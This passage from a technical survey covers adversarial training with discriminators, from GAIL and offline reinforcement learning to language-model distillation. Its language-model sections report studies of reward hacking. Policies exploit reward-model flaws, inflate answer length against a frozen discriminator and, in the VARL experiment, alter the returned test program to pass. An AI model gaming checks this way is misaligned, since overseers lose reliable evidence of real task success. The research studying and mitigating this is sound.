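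Kamalaruban and colleagues proved theorems about tiny games such as the two-variable game $f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$. Its equilibrium is $(0,0)$, but the gradients also vanish on the curve $\theta\omega=0.5$, which contains no equilibria. They proved that standard gradient methods, in the limit of small steps, get stuck on this curve if they start with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5. With added noise, the product falls slightly below 0.5 on average after two steps. This proves that the noisy method can escape the curve, but not that it reaches the equilibrium, and the proof does not cover neural networks.

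The experiments are more encouraging. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated control tasks, with five runs per task and an adversary that supplied 10% of each action. They then tested the policies with masses and frictions absent from training. The noisy method was more robust overall than two gradient-based alternatives, and it succeeded on an inverted pendulum task where the earlier method had failed.

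It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the mixed equilibrium, for two reasons. The noisy method has an extra parameter, so the search for good settings covered 24 combinations for it and only 6 for the standard method. More importantly, a version with Langevin noise and no adversary performed about as well. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from the noise, perhaps because it favours policies that tolerate small changes to their weights.

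Later mathematics has clarified what noise can do in an idealised version of the method, with an infinite population of noisy players on each side. If this system converges, it does so to a unique equilibrium, slightly blurred by the noise. For some time it was an open problem whether it always converges. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, showed that it does not. Their counterexample is a modified version of the game $xy$:

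$$f(x,y)=\alpha xy+g(x)-g(y), \qquad g(z)=\frac{z^4}{12}-\frac{z^2}{2}$$

The added terms push the players away from the centre when they are close to it and pull them back when they are far out. Without noise, every path that doesn't start exactly at the centre ends up on the same loop around it, which is nearly a circle of radius 2 when $\alpha$ is large. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that when the coupling $\alpha$ is strong and the noise is weak, a population that starts close to the loop follows it forever.

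*Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a population that starts close enough to the mixed equilibrium converges to it exponentially fast. With a finite number of players $N$, the population stays within a small error of the equilibrium for a time that grows exponentially with $N$. Modified dynamics can converge from any starting point. One modification lets one side adapt much faster than the other, which resembles the double loop of Zhang and colleagues. Another has each player follow a running average of past gradients, for which *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves exponential convergence.

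None of these theorems directly covers the algorithm that Kamalaruban and colleagues ran. It uses a single pair of networks, while the theory assumes a large population. It also averages weights, while the convergent variant averages gradients. The counterexample therefore does not prove that their method will cycle, but nobody has proved that it will converge or that the policy it returns has the worst-case performance guarantee of an equilibrium policy.

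## Simulated control with a discriminator as guide

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this often works poorly. Supervised learning normally assumes that all examples come independently from the same distribution. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next, so one small error can lead it to states the demonstrator never visited, where it may make more errors.

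Suppose a cloned policy errs on 1% of steps in familiar states, and that after its first error every later step is also wrong. On average it then takes about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task, 2.0 in a 20-step task and 10.9 in a 50-step task. If errors had no after-effects, the 50-step average would be 0.5. For short tasks, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. This quadratic growth is the "barrier" in the title of *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021).

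Ross and colleagues' solution is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the states the policy actually reaches, which only works if the demonstrator is available during training. GAIL needs only the original recordings, but the policy has to practise in the environment.

### How GAIL trains a policy

The algorithm of Ho and Ermon starts with a set of expert trajectories and with a policy and a discriminator that both have random weights. It then repeats four steps:

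1. Run the policy in the simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator by one gradient step, so that it better separates these state-action pairs from the expert's.
3. Score every recorded pair with the updated discriminator, and estimate the value of each action by adding up the discounted scores from that point on.
4. Shift the policy towards actions with higher values, within a limit on its KL divergence from the policy before the update.

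The sum in step 3 counters compounding error. Suppose the reward is $-\log(1-D)$ and one action keeps the policy among the expert's usual states for the next 20 steps. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 at every step, each step earns 0.69, or 13.9 in total without discounting. Another action may look just as plausible at first but lead away from those states. If the discriminator gives each of the next 20 steps a 5% chance of coming from the expert, the total is 1.0. Behavioural cloning ignores this difference because it scores each action without accounting for its consequences.

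### GAIL's results from 2016

Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid body walk. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded some of its trajectories, each about 50 state-action pairs long. The imitators never received the true reward. Behavioural cloning used the same demonstrations and the same network architecture as GAIL. The table gives average returns on seven of the tasks for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations.

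| Task (trajectories, few/many) | Random policy | Expert | Cloning, few | GAIL, few | Cloning, many | GAIL, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1/10) | 19 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 177 | 200 |
| Hopper (4/25) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah (4/25) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Walker2d (4/25) | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Ant (4/25) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
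| Humanoid (80/240) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (4/18) | −43 | −4 | −11 | −67 | −5 | −8 |

With four demonstrations, GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while behavioral cloning did about as well as a random policy or worse. The flexible discriminator was not always necessary, since an older method that learns only linear cost functions also matched the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations. However, that method did worse than a random policy on Ant.

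Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target, is the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored below a random policy. A small bonus for randomness improved its return from −67 to −32, still well below cloning's.

The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of runs. Ho and Ermon trained seven policies per setting on the four small tasks, but only one on the five larger ones, where GAIL's lead is greatest. Cloning's return on Walker2d fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,264 with 18, which shows how erratic single runs can be. The gaps on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid with few demonstrations are probably too large to be due to this variation, but the exact figures are not reliable.

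GAIL also needs a lot of interaction with the environment to learn from few demonstrations. On Humanoid, it used as few as 4,000 state-action pairs from the expert but generated 75 million of its own. Ho and Ermon note that training the experts on the true reward took a comparable amount of interaction.

In simulation, researchers can measure the gap to the expert exactly, because the true reward is known, and can repeat the same conditions as often as needed. They can't see how a policy handles delays, wear or sensor faults that the simulator leaves out. These experiments also provide little evidence about policy drift. Every GAIL policy started from random weights, so the results show that a discriminator can guide a policy to good behaviour, but not whether it can keep a good policy from getting worse. The experiments are ten years old, and the more recent imitation studies below use GAIL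 as a baseline.

### Drift from one update to the next

A discriminator can also compare a policy with its previous version. *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (Touati, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added such a comparison to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. PPO limits each update by clipping the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, further change in that direction no longer increases the objective.

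This controls the policy's actions, but the update also depends on which states the policy visits. PPO estimates the benefit of a change from states that the old policy visited, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the new policy goes elsewhere. Touati and colleagues start from a known bound:

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \epsilon\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d_{\pi'}\,\|\,d_\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi')$ is the new policy's true return and $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the estimate from the old policy's data. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' discounted state visits, and $\epsilon$ depends on how much the new policy's actions gain or lose over the old policy's in any state. Limiting how much action probabilities change bounds this distance only loosely, because the bound includes a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. In the earlier track example,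 two policies that agreed on 99% of actions still had very different occupancy measures.

Touati and colleagues therefore penalise the divergence between the visits themselves. The difficulty is that the new policy has not yet run, so there are no samples of its visits. Their solution uses the fact that the average score over a policy's discounted visits equals $1-\gamma$ times the expected discounted sum of scores from the start. Instead of a discriminator that scores single pairs, they train a function $g$ that estimates this sum for the new policy:

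$$D(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) = \max_g\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a\sim\pi'}[g(s_0,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\phi^*\big(g(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s',a')]\big)\big]\Big\}$$

The first average uses only starting states $s_0$ and the actions the new policy chooses in them. The second uses state-action pairs from the old policy, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the new policy would take in it. The choice of divergence determines the function $\phi^*$, and the main experiments use the KL divergence. The new policy maximises PPO's usual objective minus a multiple of $D$. The new policy therefore acts as the generator, $g$ as the discriminator, and the old policy's behaviour as the reference data.

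They compared PPO with and without this penalty on 19 randomly selected Atari games, with ten runs per game. The average final score was higher with the penalty in 13 games. In Asterix it rose from 4,300 to 6,200, but in BattleZone it fell from 29,000 to 19,000. Some of the gains are too small to distinguish from noise, such as the rise from 1,388 to 1,414 in Gopher, where both averages have standard errors of about 400. On simulated robots, again with ten runs, the learning curves are better with the penalty on most tasks.

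The number of discriminator updates per policy update needs careful balancing. Five worked well, but with fewer the discriminator lagged behind the policy, and with more it overfitted the current batch. The method also still needed PPO's clipping in addition to the penalty. Without clipping, the policy learned faster at first and then collapsed.

Of these studies, this one addresses drift between updates most directly, but the evidence that it reduces drift is indirect, since the main results are scores rather than measured changes in the policy's visits. The reference also moves with every update, so the penalty, like GAIL's limit on each step, does not rule out gradual drift.

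### Staying near recorded data while improving on it

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset. The policy has to stay fairly close to that data because value estimates for unrecorded actions can be much too high, and the agent can't try those actions in the environment during training to correct the estimates. A discriminator seems well suited to keeping the policy close to the data, since it can learn which actions look like recorded ones.

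The approach had performed poorly in practice, which *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Kumar et al., 2022) attributes to conflicting objectives. Records usually mix good and bad actions. The policy must reproduce both to fool the discriminator, but must avoid the bad ones to maximise its return. The paper proves that the best compromise is in general a reweighted version of the data, which a discriminator can still tell from the original. The discriminator therefore keeps an advantage, and the policy does poorly on both objectives.

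Their method, DASCO, adds an auxiliary generator that produces whatever the policy leaves out. The discriminator compares the data with an equal mixture of the two generators' actions. If $p_D$ is the data distribution and $p_\pi$ the policy's, a perfect match requires

$$p_{\text{aux}}(a) = 2p_D(a) - p_\pi(a)$$

Suppose that in some state 30% of the recorded actions are good, 50% mediocre and 20% bad. The policy can choose the good action 60% of the time and the mediocre one 40%. The auxiliary generator then produces 60% mediocre and 40% bad actions, and the mixture matches the data exactly. If the policy tries an action that never occurs in the data, the auxiliary generator would need a negative probability to compensate. The discriminator can detect the resulting mismatch and push the policy back.

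A policy can therefore improve on its reference data while taking only actions that appear in them. This addresses the complaint that the KL penalty hinders improvements as well as drift. However, in this idealised solution the policy can at most double an action's frequency, so an excellent action that makes up 5% of the records can reach only 10%.

Vuong and colleagues tested DASCO on a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. They made new datasets by adding noise, and sometimes a systematic bias, to the recorded actions, with strengths that varied across the maze. The baselines were CQL, which estimates values pessimistically, and IQL, which trains only on recorded actions. Over three runs per dataset, DASCO scored 90.2 on the biased medium maze, against 66.7 for CQL and 48.0 for IQL. On the biased large maze, it only narrowly led CQL, 63.9 to 61.7. For all methods, Vuong and colleagues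 selected policies by their true performance, which someone with only offline data could not do.

Removing DASCO's auxiliary generator lowered the score from 63.9 to 55.0 on the biased large maze, and from 93.8 to 79.8 on a HalfCheetah dataset. In some mazes, a simpler component mattered even more. DASCO gives less weight to an action's estimated value when the discriminator rates the action as unlikely. Without this weighting, scores on two standard large-maze datasets fell from 64.4 and 74.1 to zero. So the discriminator helps partly by limiting the effect of exaggerated value estimates, in addition to its role in the GAN game.

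These tests concern robustness to flawed data. The noise and bias affected the recorded actions, while the maze and the robot stayed the same.

### How far to trust a learned world model

Another way to use fixed records is to learn a world model from them, which predicts the next state and reward, and train the policy inside it. But the policy may move into situations where the model is wrong and learn to exploit its errors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a discriminator to limit this risk in *Model-based Offline Policy Optimization with Adversarial Network*. In their method, MOAN, the generator is the world model rather than the policy.

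The discriminator learns to distinguish the model's predicted transitions from recorded ones. The world model learns both to predict the recorded transitions accurately and to produce transitions that the discriminator classifies as real. When the policy trains in the model, MOAN subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward. The penalty is meant to be large where the model is uncertain or where the discriminator rates a transition as unrealistic. In the printed formula, however, the penalty grows with the probability that a transition is real. This looks like an error in the sign or the labels, but it is worth checking before implementing the method.

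Yang and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. They trained with five seeds on 12 datasets, which covered four kinds of recorded behaviour for each of three simulated bodies. They count MOAN as best on seven datasets, but this includes every score within 5% of the top. It had the highest average on three and tied for the highest on one.

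The comparison with MOPO is more informative because MOPO has a similar world model but a handcrafted penalty. MOAN scored higher on all 12 datasets, for example 101.3 against 28.0 on one Hopper dataset. However, all baseline scores came from earlier papers, so differences in tuning or software may explain part of the gap. On a single Hopper dataset, MOAN's penalties followed the world model's actual errors more closely, while MOPO's were mostly too high.

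Tests on Hopper also support a moderate amount of adversarial training. Too little weight on the discriminator's signal gave mediocre results, and too much could make training unstable. MOAN did less well on the Walker2d dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour, where it averaged 83.4 and the best baseline reached 110.1.

### Noisy observations

A policy may imitate well in training and still fail when its sensors become less accurate. Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, tried to make GAIL less sensitive to such noise with a smoothness constraint. A function is locally Lipschitz if a small change in its input can change its output only by a proportionate amount. They penalised the discriminator for the largest change that a small shift $\delta$ in the observed state could cause:

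$$R = \text{average over } (s,a) \text{ of } \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\,|D(s+\delta,a)-D(s,a)|$$

Finding the exact maximum would take too much computation, so the method approximates it with ten gradient steps. Another version applies a similar penalty to the policy, based on how much its action probabilities change.

The case for smoothing the policy is plain, since a smooth policy acts similarly on a clean and a slightly noisy observation. Smoothing the discriminator can only help indirectly. Memarian and colleagues prove that a smooth reward leads to smooth optimal action values under certain conditions. Their bound contains the sum

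$$1+\gamma C+(\gamma C)^2+\dots$$

where $C$ describes roughly how much the effect of a small change in the state grows at each step. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the sum is about 9 if $C = 0.9$ and 100 if $C = 1$, but it is infinite if $C = 1.02$. The theorem may therefore offer no protection where it matters most, for example when a walking robot is about to fall and small disturbances grow quickly. Smooth action values also do not guarantee a smooth policy, because the best action can change abruptly when two actions have nearly equal values.

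Memarian and colleagues tested both versions on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, adding Gaussian noise of varying strength to the observations after training. They compared them with ordinary GAIL and with GAIL trained with random noise, reporting results for the latter at the best noise level they tried. Both smoothed versions generally kept higher returns under noise than the baselines, and policies that were less sensitive to small shifts tended to do better. The gain over training with random noise is notable because that is the obvious simpler alternative.

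The strength of this evidence is hard to assess because the results appear only as curves and the number of runs is not stated. In one case, smoothing the discriminator brought no improvement on HalfCheetah when the size of shifts was measured by the largest change in any one coordinate. Other researchers use smooth discriminators to stabilise GAIL's training, which is a separate benefit from robustness to noise after training.

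### Adapting an imitation policy online

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) returns to compounding error with a method that has an offline and an online phase. Its framework, RAIL, combines a small set of expert demonstrations with a much larger set of mixed-quality data, including recordings of random behaviour. The mixed-quality data expose the policy to many states that an expert would never enter.

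A discriminator learns to tell the two sets apart, and its output $d(s,a)$ determines how strongly the policy should copy each example. The weight is

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d(s,a)}{1-d(s,a)}$$

so an example with $d = 0.8$ has a weight of 4, and one with $d = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.11. The policy then learns by weighted behavioural cloning. Unlike GAIL, it does not need reinforcement learning or practice in a simulator during this phase.

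The imbalance between the datasets can distort these weights. If there are 100 times as many mixed examples as expert ones, an ordinary discriminator scores a pair equally typical of both sets at about 0.01 instead of 0.5. Yoon and Seo estimate the true ratio separately, with simple statistical models of each dataset, and pull the discriminator towards that estimate, especially early in training. In a comparison without noise, this correction raised scores by 3 to 6 points on four simulated bodies.

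They then tested the offline policies at four fixed levels of observation noise and averaged ten runs. The baselines were plain cloning; Stable BC, which uses knowledge of the dynamics to make the policy more stable; and CCIL, which generates corrective examples with a learned world model. Without noise, all methods scored about the same. The table shows the D4RL scores at the highest noise level. For the last column, RAIL's additional data came only from the dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour.

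| Body | Cloning | Stable BC | CCIL | RAIL | RAIL, narrow extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10.5 | 47.0 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 12.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.0 | 19.5 | 42.4 | 49.6 | 5.9 |
| Walker2d | 1.3 | 24.4 | 22.7 | 48.6 | 11.3 |
| Ant | 5.6 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 38.7 | 3.3 |

RAIL had the best score on every body, but judging by the last column, most of its advantage seems to depend on broad data. With the narrow set, it did little better than plain cloning on Hopper and Walker2d and no better on the other two. No test appears to clone the full mixed data without the discriminator's weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the discriminator.

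In the online phase, RAIL uses its statistical models of the offline data to estimate how familiar each new state is. If familiarity stays low for more than a set number of steps, it begins to update the policy without rewards or new demonstrations. It treats the policy's recent experience as another mixed-quality dataset, retrains the discriminator on it and clones the actions that look most like the expert's.

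Yoon and Seo compared this with online versions of plain cloning, GAIL and a method called Beyond Imitation, all of which started from RAIL's offline policy. This comes closer to a test of policy drift than the original GAIL experiments, since a policy that was already trained could get worse. Plain cloning deteriorated because it treated its own mistakes as expert actions. GAIL improved, but less than RAIL. Updating only after a detected shift gave better results than updating all the time and cut training time by about 54%. RAIL's returns fluctuated less than GAIL's on three bodies but more on Ant, where their average deviation from a smoothed curve was 14.8, compared with 10.1 for GAIL.

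None of the studies in this section tests sustained environment drift. Memarian and colleagues, like Yoon and Seo, add noise to the observations, but each test keeps the noise at one level and the physics unchanged. Drift could easily be tested in a simulator by weakening a robot's motors slightly after every attempt and recording how the robot's return changes.

RAIL's design gives some reason to doubt that it would pass such a test. Its detector uses only states, so it might not react if a weakened robot still passed through familiar positions and velocities while its usual actions became less effective. Even after an update began, RAIL would only reweight actions that the policy already takes, because it avoids exploration by design. It would have no direct way to discover an action that the weaker motors required but that neither the demonstrators nor the policy had tried.

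## Language models trained with a discriminator

In simulated control, researchers know the true reward, but no formula measures how helpful an answer is or how good a story is. Developers of language models therefore often use a reward model, a network that learns from a fixed set of human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then usually freeze the reward model and train the policy to earn high scores from it.

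### Why a fixed reward model loses validity

A reward model is reliable mainly for answers similar to those in its training data. The policy writes such answers at first, but during training it starts to produce kinds of answers missing from that data. Some of these get scores that are far too high, and reinforcement learning favours them, so the errors do not average out. *RLAC* (2025), a paper on training models for free-form text and code, notes that a KL penalty stabilises training but also limits how far the policy can explore.

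Reward models can make crude errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to search for such errors in three leading reward models. One with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, one with 70 billion to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and one with 340 billion to answers without punctuation.

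In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that during training on clinical counselling and creative writing, the reward model's score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Habits that raised the score spread to most answers, and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score directly. To counter this, they update the reward during training by having a language model periodically read the policy's recent answers and write penalties for new bad habits.

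A co-trained discriminator also updates the reward, but it learns the penalties from data. As in the earlier example with two actions, any habit that becomes more common in the policy's answers than in the reference data starts to lower an answer's score. The method needs examples to imitate, and the score measures how closely an answer resembles them, which is not always the same as quality.

### Distilling a closed model

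Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Closed commercial models may provide only text, so the student normally learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token. This is behavioural cloning for text, so errors can compound when the student continues its own text.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their alternative Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The student and the teacher answer the same prompt, and the discriminator $D$ gives each answer a score. Its loss depends on the difference:

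$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $y_T$ is the teacher's answer and $y_S$ is the student's. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the teacher's is higher by 2, and 2.13 if the student's is higher by 2. This discriminator only has to rank two answers to the same prompt, whereas an ordinary GAN discriminator evaluates each sample separately.

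The student's reward is the score the discriminator gives its answer. A policy gradient method called GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for the score, and it trains on the student's new answers after each student update.

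Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and trained five student models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o then graded answers to 500 held-out prompts against reference answers it had written itself. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Before | Ordinary distillation | GAD | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, GAD |
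|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD outscored ordinary distillation by about 1.5 points for the Qwen students and about half a point for the Llama students. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with GAD came close to the 7-billion-parameter one trained with ordinary distillation. GAD's lead was larger on three sets of prompts from other sources, where ordinary distillation lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's average from 49.5 to 49.1, while GAD raised it to 51.0. In almost all comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

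Students trained by ordinary distillation shared more short word sequences with the teacher than GAD students did but scored lower, so they seem to have copied its phrasing more than its quality. However, GAD may reduce variety. In a toy experiment, Ye and colleagues gave the teacher a distribution with several peaks and the student a simpler one. The GAD student concentrated on peaks it could reach, whereas the ordinary student spread its probability over all of them. This may suit a small model that cannot imitate everything, but it is also a mild form of mode collapse, which grades for single answers would not reveal.

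### A frozen and a co-trained discriminator

The most relevant experiment for policy drift compares GAD with a version that freezes the discriminator. Ye and colleagues first trained a student by ordinary distillation for one pass through the data. They then trained a discriminator on this student's answers for two passes, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began reward hacking and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average and close to the limit of 1,536. With the co-trained discriminator, they saw no sign of reward hacking in a run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

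The frozen discriminator had learned to distinguish one particular student's answers from the teacher's. Its training data probably contained few, if any, rambling answers of 1,300 tokens, so it had not learned to score them low. A co-trained discriminator receives such answers as negative examples as soon as the student generates them.

Co-training did not entirely remove the drift in length, though. Before distillation, the 14-billion student wrote 322 tokens on average, slightly fewer than the teacher. After GAD it wrote 439, a third more than the teacher. Ye and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to consider the level of detail when grading, so some of GAD's higher scores may come from longer answers. They also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length, so the lengths in the table partly reflect this selection and may understate how far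 answer lengths drifted during training.

### Keeping the two models in balance

GAD needs a warm-up, in which the student learns from the teacher's answers by ordinary distillation while the discriminator learns to rank the two models' answers. Ye and colleagues removed each half of the warm-up in turn for the 7-billion-parameter student. They also tried a larger discriminator.

| Version | Main test prompts | Other prompts |
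|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Discriminator with 14 billion parameters | 50.5 | 49.9 |

Without its own warm-up, the discriminator gave so little useful feedback that the student did worse than with ordinary distillation. If the student had no warm-up, the discriminator could tell its outputs from the teacher's too easily. When Ye and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss with the usual GAN classification loss, the 3-billion-parameter student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9, losing most of its lead over ordinary distillation.

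Later papers look for weaknesses in other parts of the method. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) considers which student answers the discriminator should train on, and adds lasting comparisons to stabilise the reward. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is turning scores into advantages. This step can amplify noise in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Eight answers with scores spread evenly from 2.00 to 2.07 get the same advantages as eight with scores spread evenly from 0 to 7, even though the smaller differences may be pure noise.

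Another objection is the compute and memory required. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. *SODA* (2026) points out that the discriminator doubles the memory requirement and that every update needs several complete answers per prompt. It proposes a simpler method that relies only partly on the student's own answers.

### Adding a discriminator to a correctness check

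For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Such a check does not drift with the policy, but it covers only part of what people want. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines such a check with a discriminator in a method called VARL. GAPT, a method for live music accompaniment covered in a later section, also combines a task reward with a co-trained discriminator.

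VARL multiplies the two signals:

$$R = c(y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the policy's answer. $c(y)$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. $D$ is the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The function $\phi$ extracts the part of the answer that the discriminator receives, such as the final code without the reasoning.

When the check has a loophole, multiplying its result by the discriminator's score works better than adding the two. Suppose a pass counts as 1, and an answer that cheats always passes but gets only 0.05 from the discriminator. Honest answers get 0.5 from the discriminator and pass 20% of the time. Adding gives a reward of 1.05 for cheating and an average of 0.7 for honest answers, while multiplying gives 0.05 for cheating and an average of 0.1 for honest answers. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, the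 choice made little difference for fixing bugs but a large difference on a task with a flawed check.

The product also restricts which functions of $D$ can serve as the reward. Let $p(z)$ be the frequency of a feature $z$ in the demonstrations, $q(z)$ its frequency among the policy's passing answers, and $\alpha$ the share of answers that pass. If the reward uses some function $g$ of the score, its expected value is

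$$\alpha\cdot A, \qquad A=\sum_z q(z)\,g(D^*(z)), \qquad D^*(z)=\frac{p(z)}{p(z)+q(z)}$$

One common choice is $g=\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, which makes $A$ equal to $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. This is never positive, so until the match is perfect the policy gets a penalty for being correct. With a divergence of 0.5, for example, raising the pass rate from 50% to 90% changes the expected reward from −0.25 to −0.45. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive but has no upper limit, so a few unusual answers can dominate an update. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself, which stays between 0 and 1 and gives

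$$A=\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(p(z)-q(z))^2}{p(z)+q(z)}$$

The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match.

This reward encourages variety but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose human solutions come in two styles, 80% in one and 20% in the other. A policy that matches this split has $A=0.5$, and one that uses only the common style has $A=0.444$. If dropping the rare style raises the pass rate from 85% to 100%, the expected reward rises from 0.425 to 0.444 despite the lower $A$.

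### Bug fixes, stories and a flawed test

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. They compared it with fine-tuning on the demonstrations, reinforcement learning on the check alone, and training on the discriminator's score alone.

The bug-fixing experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with a human correction. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 50% to 65%, and the model's edits closely matched human edits in size. Training on the check alone reached a similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions in its prompt not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy, because the length of a fix is much easier to judge than its correctness.

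One test program contained two mistakes. It stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing, and it used Python's "exclusive or" symbol to raise a number to a power. The fine-tuned model corrected only the second mistake. The model trained on the check alone replaced the program with a different, incorrect algorithm. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and changed almost nothing else.

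The second task was to write stories from prompts posted on Reddit, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. The check was a language model that assessed whether the policy's story was better than a human one. A different, stronger model, GPT-5.5, evaluated the final results on 200 prompts. VARL raised the share of wins against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the check alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix of tone, genre and pacing.

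The third experiment bears most directly on reward hacking. A model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the unchanged test program. The training reward came from running the solution against the test program the model returned, so the model could pass by altering the test. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with the original test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as the accuracy from training on the original test. With the flawed reward alone, the model learned to alter the test instead of doing the arithmetic.

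VARL's policy also began to cheat at around step 30, but the rate soon fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the policy. The formula for the optimal discriminator supports this. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, the optimal discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 and an honest one a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

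The same formula favors cheating when the policy cheats less often than the demonstrators. If only 1% of the policy's passing answers cheat, an ideal discriminator would score a cheating answer 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, which would encourage cheating until it reached the demonstrators' 10%. VARL's final rate was about 1%, lower than the theory predicts, perhaps because a policy that hardly ever cheats produces few cheating answers to reinforce. The result shows that the method can tolerate some bad demonstrations, but it would be risky to rely on it to make a policy more honest than its demonstrators. Damani and colleagues warn that VARL will not always prevent reward hacking.

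### The comparison with a KL penalty

A simpler way to use the same data is to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, then train it on the check with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Damani and colleagues tried this with penalty strengths $\beta$ of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. On the task with the flawed test, all three versions cheated more than 96% of the time, compared with 1% for VARL. In story writing, the strongest penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones, though not as close as VARL did, and reduced the gain in win rate.

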